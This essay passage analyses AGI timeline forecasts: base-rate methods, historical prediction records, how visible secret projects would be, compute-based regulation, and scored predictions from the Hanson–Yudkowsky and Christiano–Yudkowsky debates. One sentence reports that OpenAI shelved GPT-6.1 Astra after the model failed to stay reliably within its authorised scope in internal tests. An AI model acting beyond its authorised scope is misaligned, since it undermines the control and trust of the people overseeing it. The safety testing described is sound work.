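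### Counting research or compute instead of years

A calendar year in the 1950s, when the field had few researchers, counts as much as 2026 in this calculation. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He assumed that a typical research effort grows by 4.3% a year and that AI research has grown by about 11%, which he inferred from the number of published papers. At 11%, a year contains about 2.5 times as many 1% increases (ln 1.11 ÷ ln 1.043 ≈ 2.5), so it counts as 2.5 ordinary years. This applies to past failures as well as future attempts. For the next ten years, with N = 300, the chance becomes

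25 ÷ (300 + 175 + 25 − 1) ≈ 5%,

about twice the calendar-year estimate.

His remaining version counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop an AI system. To set the starting chance, he guessed that about five doublings of compute are worth one doubling of research. He based this on an image-recognition test for which better methods had reduced the compute needed 44-fold, equivalent to 5.5 doublings of compute, while total research effort roughly doubled.

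Three hundred years of growth at 4.3% is about 18 doublings of research. At five to one, that is about 91 doublings of compute, or 27 powers of ten. The chance of success is then roughly

k ÷ (27 + n + k),

where n is the number of powers of ten by which compute has already grown and k is the number still to come. On Davidson's figures, n was about 18 when OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, and Grok 4 raised it to about 21. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year for another ten years, k is 6 and the chance is about 11%. If spending slows and k is only 3, the chance is about 6%.

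Davidson's own estimates are for AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020:

| Assumptions | Calendar years | Researcher-years | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low starting chance | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Central starting chance | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| High starting chance | 9% | 15% | 22% |
| High starting chance, failures counted only from 2000 | 12% | 25% | 28% |

Computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable around 2000. Someone who thinks AGI was impossible before then has far fewer failures to count. Davidson combined the different versions, along with some chance that AGI is impossible, into a central estimate of 8% by 2036 (with a range of 1 to 18%) and 20% by 2100. He defined AGI more strictly than usual, as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost.

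His compute forecasts were soon out of date. In his cautious case, the largest training run in 2036 would cost $100 million, with each operation costing a hundredth of its 2020 price. That comes to about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. By this count, nearly all the attempts he expected over 16 years in his cautious case took place within five, without producing AGI.

### What base rates leave out

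Davidson deliberately excludes evidence about how close current AI is to AGI. His method gives the same answer whether someone thinks GPT-6 Astra is nearly AGI or a dead end. For language models, this leaves out most of what we know. The loss is smaller for an undiscovered idea, because we have little evidence about it.

One objection is that nobody ever carried out a "first trial" of AGI. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an illustrated guide to the method, thought it made no sense to give such a trial a probability and let it influence every later one. Davidson defends the trials as a way of spreading probability over the total time, research or compute that AGI might take, so they don't need to be real. That is a fair answer, but it means the result depends mostly on how the forecaster chooses to spread the probability.

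The method also can't predict which project will succeed, because the estimate covers every route. Suppose the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 2.6% and a small project would be responsible for one success in five. The chance of AGI from a small project is then about 0.5%, but the one-in-five figure has to come from outside the method. Even the choice of unit partly assumes a route. The compute version raises the estimate whenever a large company builds a bigger cluster, but the cluster would be irrelevant if the missing idea ran on a single graphics card. For that kind of idea, counting years or researchers makes more sense.

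### The record of predicted dates

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. A cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to sound important but too far away for anyone to hold the forecaster to it.

But repeating "twenty years" can also be reasonable, as it is with the 20-sided die. A median of 20 years implies a chance of about 3.4% each year. If that had been the true chance since 1956, the probability of 70 years without AGI would be

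0.5^(70/20) ≈ 9%.

So anyone who had kept giving that median since 1956 was probably too optimistic, but this one non-event isn't enough to be sure. Many of the dates in the collection were also still in the future. The average was 2040 and the median 2030.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of other people. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced this finding to a spreadsheet error. The public dataset didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. According to AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, the comparison had used a nearly random mixture of people, including experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who listened to experts. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake because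 he and Armstrong had published their data.

The correction doesn't show that experts predict better. AI Impacts didn't repeat the comparison with the corrected classifications. It plotted predictions from AI researchers, AGI researchers, futurists and others separately, and thought they looked fairly different. Because AGI hasn't arrived, nobody can say which group was more accurate. AI Impacts also removed entries that weren't really about general AI and added some missing ones, which left 65 predictions and moved the average date to 2046, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

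Early AI researchers have a reputation for wild optimism, which may come partly from the few who made public predictions. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares six early predictions with a survey of 63 people by the AI researcher Donald Michie in the early 1970s. The survey's respondents were apparently more pessimistic than the people who made those six predictions, and not much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys.

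### What would reveal a project

Even if the date of a breakthrough is unpredictable, outsiders can look for the people working on it. How much they can see depends on the project's size:

| Sign | Frontier company or state project | Well-funded neolab | Team with ten chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Over 100,000 for one training run | Perhaps 12,000, usually rented | Ten |
| Power | About 200 megawatts | About 16 megawatts, in shared data centres | 14 kilowatts |
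| Hiring | Thousands of staff | A few dozen, some of them famous | Too few to notice |
| Publishing | Methods mostly secret | Little on methods, but public funding rounds | Perhaps open papers with few readers |
| Possible leaks | Staff, suppliers, investors and customers | Staff, investors and suppliers | A handful of people |

The chip figures are based on a training run the size of Grok 4's, completed in 100 days, and on Recursive's $410 million contract, spread over two years at $2 an hour per H100. Including cooling, ten H100s use about as much power as two home electric-car chargers.

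Silence can be informative if it is unusual. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that their governments must be working on a bomb. Physicists had published often on fission until then, so the change was obvious. Frontier AI companies have kept most of their methods secret for years, so we learn nothing from another unpublished method. If several academics working on the same unusual idea stopped publishing at the same time, that might mean more, although they could also have lost their funding or changed jobs.

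A large project is more likely to leak because more people know about it. The Manhattan Project employed over 100,000 people, and most of the public heard of it only after Hiroshima, but Soviet spies had been passing on its secrets for years. A big project can therefore surprise the public without surprising a determined rival. A team of fifteen working on an idea that nobody takes seriously is less likely to leak or attract spies.

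One commenter on the fire alarm essay argued that seeing no sign of a secret AGI is still weak evidence against it. How weak depends on how visible the project would be. Suppose we start with a 5% chance that somebody is close to AGI. If such a project would leave visible signs 90% of the time and we see none, the chance falls to

(0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%.

If the project would leave signs only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives 4.5%, so we have learned almost nothing by looking.

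### What compute thresholds miss

Several laws use training compute to decide which developers need scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's developer must then notify the European Commission. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. These thresholds work well for large projects, because developers can estimate the compute before training starts and would struggle to hide that many chips.

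Byrnes's estimate of about 2 × 10²² FLOP is 500 times below the European threshold and 5,000 times below the Californian one. Lowering the threshold to 10²² FLOP would cover his hypothetical project, but also every training run that costs more than about $14,000. Regulators would have to pick out the dangerous run from a vast number of ordinary experiments by universities and small companies.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says it would help governments only marginally to know where all the giant data centres are and what code they run, because he expects the crucial work to be open research on toy models. He thinks regulation of that research is too unlikely to be worth discussing. Some of the researchers describe their methods as more "robust" or "controllable" than language models, which can make work on more capable AI sound like safety research. An official could read the crucial paper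 and not recognise it, because picking it out from thousands of others would require knowing which idea was going to work.

Thresholds would be more useful if Greenblatt is right that a cruder version of the method will come first. A version that needed a thousand times more compute would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the European threshold but below California's. Governments might then notice the method before it needed much less compute.

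### What large companies hold back

Chip counts show how big a project is, but not what its models can do. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, The Next Web, 2026). Many came with proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. People outside the company could not have discovered this ability by testing its public models.

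Companies may also hold a model back because it isn't safe enough. OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). A ranking of released models would leave Astra out. If safety problems become more common as models improve, delays like this could grow, and release dates would become a worse guide to what companies already have.

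Outside evaluators can reduce this gap when a company gives them access. METR found faster progress at Anthropic when it included the company's unreleased models. But evaluators can't ask for access to a project they haven't heard of.

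## How earlier predictions about the route have fared

Some people who argued about the route to AGI also predicted what the years before it would look like. We can check many of those predictions now, even though AGI hasn't arrived.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on how AI would develop

The most detailed check is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review that covers about 700 pages of the 2008 debate and its follow-ups. For each prediction, the reviewer asked whether later events would have surprised Yudkowsky's followers or Hanson's more, and concluded that Hanson had done a little better. Several commenters disagreed, and events since 2023 have changed some of the answers.

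| Prediction | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hanson: serious AI projects will want Cyc's hand-written knowledge | Contradicted |
| Hanson: brain emulation is slightly more likely than programmed AI to come first | Undecided, but now looks unlikely |
| Hanson: AI designs will converge, and improvements will spread | Borne out |
| Yudkowsky: even similar AIs will find it hard to exchange what they have learned | Partly borne out |
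| Yudkowsky: algorithms will matter much more than compute | Contradicted so far |
| Hanson: AI will need the knowledge people have accumulated | Borne out for current models, undecided for AGI |
| Yudkowsky: an AI that does one skilled job about as well as people will be able to learn many | Borne out so far |
| Yudkowsky: about ten insights separate AI from superhuman ability | Undecided |
| Yudkowsky: a small team can build AGI | Undecided |
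| Hanson: many firms will improve AI together | Partly borne out |

Hanson was most clearly wrong about Cyc, Lenat's hand-written database. Yudkowsky proposed testing such programs by replacing every English name in them with a random string and seeing what they could still do. A chess program would play exactly as before, but in Cyc, "Bob works as an engineer" would become something like "G17 R4 G52", and nothing would connect those symbols to a person or a job. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong kind, and today's leading models don't need Cyc.

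Whole-brain emulation means scanning a human brain in detail and running the copy on a computer. Nobody is close to this. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Hanson had leaned only slightly towards emulation, so the slow progress counts only a little against his prediction.

Hanson did much better on how designs would spread. Yudkowsky saw incompatible designs at every AGI conference and expected that an AI's improvements to itself would not transfer to other AIs. Hanson answered that new technologies usually start in many versions and then settle on one, which makes sharing easier. Most leading models now use transformers, and a better transformer can help with speech, images and text.

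Yudkowsky also thought that two AIs of the same design would have thoughts "written in a different language". The reviewer counted this against him because people can sometimes combine two models by averaging their parameters. Commenters pointed out that this generally works only if the models started with the same parameters and shared their early training. Suppose one network has a neuron that responds to red, followed by one that responds to round shapes, and a separately trained network has them in the opposite order. Averaging them gives two neurons that each respond weakly to both. Yudkowsky was therefore right that separately trained models encode things differently, but developers can get around this by training one model on another's answers, as DeepSeek did when it used R1 to train smaller models.

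On compute, events have gone strongly against him. He roughly estimated in 2008 that an ordinary desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a person's, and that one from 1996 might be enough. Hanson thought most successes came when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods on a larger scale. AlexNet fits that account, because its inventors combined known methods and used graphics chips to train a much bigger network. One commenter estimated that the compute in a training run then grew more than 10,000-fold by 2020, while better methods cut the compute needed for AlexNet's score 44-fold. Counted in logarithms, methods contributed at most

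ln 44 ÷ (ln 44 + ln 10,000) ≈ 29%

of the combined gain.

This calculation is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, because extra compute is useless without a method that can use it. Another commenter imagined sending either modern chips or the transformer paper back to 2008, and thought the paper would have helped more. Yudkowsky's claim about desktops is about what is possible, so it could still turn out to be true, and Byrnes believes something similar today. But anyone who accepted Yudkowsky's view in 2008 would have expected projects with small budgets to achieve much more than they did.

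The two men also disagreed about how much of humanity's existing knowledge an AI would need. Hanson imagined leaving a group of people with better brains in a forest, and thought the rest of society would still outcompete them. Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could do without much of that knowledge. In 2017 he cited AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying any human games. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for narrow tools of this kind. The reviewer added that later programs for StarCraft II and Dota 2 had needed human data, although OpenAI had said that its Dota program used none.

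Language models matter more here because they learn from much of what people have written. Even the reinforcement learning that now uses so much compute usually starts from a model trained on human text. Hanson has so far been right that AI would need human knowledge, but he was wrong to think that people should enter it by hand.

Yudkowsky did better on generality. He doubted that AI could do a job such as biology research about as well as people without being able to learn many other jobs. The best models for programming in 2026 are general ones, which people also use to write and translate. He later said he had predicted in the debate that simple designs would generalise widely, but the reviewer searched for this prediction and couldn't find it. One commenter thought Yudkowsky still deserved credit, because Hanson's admiration for Cyc suggested that Hanson would have expected a simple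 text predictor to fail.

The number of insights is harder to judge. Yudkowsky guessed about ten, or possibly just one or two important ones, while Hanson expected a few big insights and many small ones. The reviewer favoured Hanson, partly because Sam Altman had described GPT-4 as the result of many little improvements. A commenter disagreed and predicted that within two or three years somebody would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency with very simple code and at most two insights beyond GPT-3. DeepSeek-V3 arrived within that time and performed as well as GPT-4o on many tests, but Barnett counted 17 innovations in its pretraining, some of them older than GPT-3. That count favours Hanson. Yudkowsky's guess looks better if we weigh insights by their effect, because Gundlach and colleagues credit just two changes with 88% of the measured gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023.

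### Whether small teams have failed

In 2006 Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), was raising money to build a self-improving AI. Garfinkel (2022) reports in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* that Yudkowsky had predicted his team would be able to develop AGI before 2010. That prediction failed, but it was about one team and one date.

People who commented on the 2023 review disagreed about the broader claim. One saw an "obvious advantage" for Hanson on the importance of compute, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output, and for Yudkowsky on short timelines and general designs. He thought it reasonable to wait to judge most other questions because the decisive period hadn't come. Another commenter believed that language models had brought no progress towards AGI. If so, the success of the companies that make them is weak evidence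 about who will build AGI.

The years without success are weak evidence by themselves. If small teams had a 1% chance of building AGI each year from 2008 to 2026, the chance of none succeeding in 18 years would be 0.99¹⁸, or about 83%. At 10% a year, it would be about 15%.

Yudkowsky's prediction is still untested, but his reasons for it have not held up. He expected compute to matter little and improvements to stay with whoever made them. Both would have helped a small team, but neither has turned out to be true. His prediction now looks less likely than it did in 2008, unless somebody finds a method that needs little compute, of the kind Byrnes expects.

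In his exchange of posts with Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote that small teams had sometimes gained sudden power, but never, as far as he could recall, with tools that rapidly improved one another. There is still no example of this in AI. But he was only partly right to expect broad participation. Many firms supply chips, data and customers, but only a few train the best models. Those few now use AI to improve their own AI, much as Hanson's imaginary company UberTool would, except that they sell most of their tools.

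### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky also had trouble finding predictions they disagreed on. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Christiano expected steady growth, while Yudkowsky expected steady growth and then a sudden catastrophe, so their predictions were much the same up to the catastrophe. They eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each.

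The bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) was on whether, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Math Olympiad would be able to win gold within the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Yudkowsky had mentioned "end of 2025" as the deadline, but Christiano later explained on the market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the AI had to exist before the contest.

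They didn't bet money. They agreed to score the result in bits, which measure how much more probability one forecaster gave to the actual outcome:

- gold: log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky
- no gold: log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano

Someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would, after one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, give him twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano thought a much smaller change would also be reasonable, since neither had studied the question carefully.

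In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to the company's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Both companies' models scored 35 out of 42, solving problems 1 to 5 and failing problem 6 (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The IMO certified Google's result, while OpenAI tested its model without officially entering (Axios, 2025, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*). The prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it.

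Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and by his exact terms none did. He defined the hardest as problem 6, but said to use problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The second exception applied in 2024, so problem 3 counted as the hardest. Google DeepMind's systems failed to solve it, though they solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed. As Willison points out, people had also translated the problems into formal language for the systems, and the systems spent up to three days on some of them.

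The forecast was about a date, so it is relevant to the route only for what the result implies about sudden progress. Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise in AI ability, from 30% to 50%. He also warned that it would provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate from.

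Even the update to 50% now looks too large. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems that AI solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. AI had already solved problems rated 30 and 40, so the medal did not clearly require a new ability. Epoch AI saw the main advance as reliability, since the models solved all five problems without a logical gap and with only one submission.

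Gradual gains in reliability can make a medal seem sudden. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each of five problems independently, it solves all five 17% of the time. At 95% per problem, it does so 77% of the time. The previous year's systems had finished one point below gold. Yudkowsky forecast the result better, but this was not the kind of jump that would let one project get far ahead of the others. Two large companies got the same score, and a smaller one, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with proofs that a computer could check.

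Christiano was more clearly right about investment. In their 2021 discussion, he expected AI to attract hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars before it became transformative. Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical because he thought regulation would make AI products hard to sell. Four technology companies alone plan to invest on that scale in 2026, though not all of the money is for AI. Christiano also expected this much investment to leave less room for surprises like AlphaGo, but it is still undecided whether he was right about that.

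### Levin and Maas's six signals

In 2020 Levin and Maas judged that the field had probably not reached the runway, the stage at which massive funding could bring AGI within a few years. They took "a few years" to mean roughly three and a half, as in the Manhattan Project, or eight at most, as in Apollo. If they were wrong, a huge project started in 2020 should have produced AGI by 2028. No government is known to have tried, so nobody can be certain they were right. The development of reasoning models is slight evidence that they were, since it took more than enlarging GPT-3.

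One of the six proposed signals of a nearby runway is a list of separate problems whose solutions would together produce AGI. This signal is only partly present. Researchers can name several abilities that current models lack, such as learning after training, but nobody has shown that the list is complete, and some items, such as better judgement, are too vague to assign to a team.

Another is a "production function", a formula that predicts results from inputs such as compute and data, which a project can use to decide what to spend more on. Developers have a good one for training loss but not for AGI, because they can't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss.

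Capital intensity is much clearer. It means progress depends more on things money can buy, such as chips, than on discoveries by a few scientists. Levin and Maas noted that training GPT-3 cost about $12 million, less than the pilot's helmet and missiles for one F-35 fighter. Grok 4's training probably cost roughly 30 to 60 times as much. Still, Meta's huge reported offer to one researcher suggests rare talent also remains a bottleneck.

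They also looked for parallel approaches, so that a project could try several ways around an obstacle and survive if most of them failed. The neolabs are trying many approaches, from learning with less data to AI that rewrites its own code. But it is unclear whether these are parallel in the same sense. The Manhattan Project's different uranium plants all made a product that physicists knew they needed, whereas the neolabs disagree about what AI is missing.

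Feedback is fast in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an attempt within minutes. It is slower for large models and long projects. If a training run takes 100 days and each run's design depends on the previous run's result, a company can complete only three a year, whatever its budget.

The remaining signal is the behaviour of key actors. Levin and Maas reasoned that a laboratory that suddenly seeks and receives vastly more money has probably found a way to use it. By that test, the growth in AI companies' spending since 2020 is strong evidence of a runway. Levin and Maas also suggested watching for governments that become more nationalistic about AI or put large, unexplained sums into companies. The US government has become more involved, but its largest programme is public, comparatively small and mainly for science.

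The spending also has an ordinary commercial explanation, since OpenAI could sensibly buy more chips just to serve its paying customers, without a plan for AGI. Investors have also given billions to laboratories that say a new idea is missing. That money pays for a search, as one would expect before the runway. By The Economist's count, the neolabs together have less than half of what OpenAI committed to compute for 2026 alone, so current methods still get far more money. SSI, which says its research is ready to scale, comes closer to what Levin and Maas had in mind.

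The signals about money are therefore much stronger than those about theory. Levin and Maas thought a runway required both, so the field may still not have reached one.

### Why these scores are uncertain

Many of the predictions were vague. For example, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI would find it easier to change its own "source code" than to sell the change to another AI. The reviewer took "source code" to include shared designs such as the transformer, and improvements to those spread easily. A commenter thought the modern equivalent was a model's learned parameters, which are much harder to transfer. Whether the prediction held up depends on which interpretation is right.

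People can also choose examples that suit them. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel calls his own examples "cherry-picked". The 2023 reviewer tried to avoid this by sticking to one debate, but he skimmed parts of it and scored only questions on which strong evidence had appeared. Scoring only those questions probably favours Hanson, who expected the future to resemble ordinary economic growth. Yudkowsky's main prediction is about a sudden event near the end, so it can't count in his favour until then.

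Seven questions are too few to say much about either man's general skill. Even with seven independent questions, one of two equally good forecasters would win by at least five to two about 45% of the time. These questions weren't independent, because the success of large neural networks decided several of them at once.

By most definitions, nobody has built AGI, which is the biggest uncertainty in judging the earlier predictions. If GPT-4 counts as AGI, as Musk has claimed in court, then a large, well-funded company built it with a partner's data centres and other people's published research, and the prediction about small teams was wrong. By stricter definitions, a small team could still take the last step.
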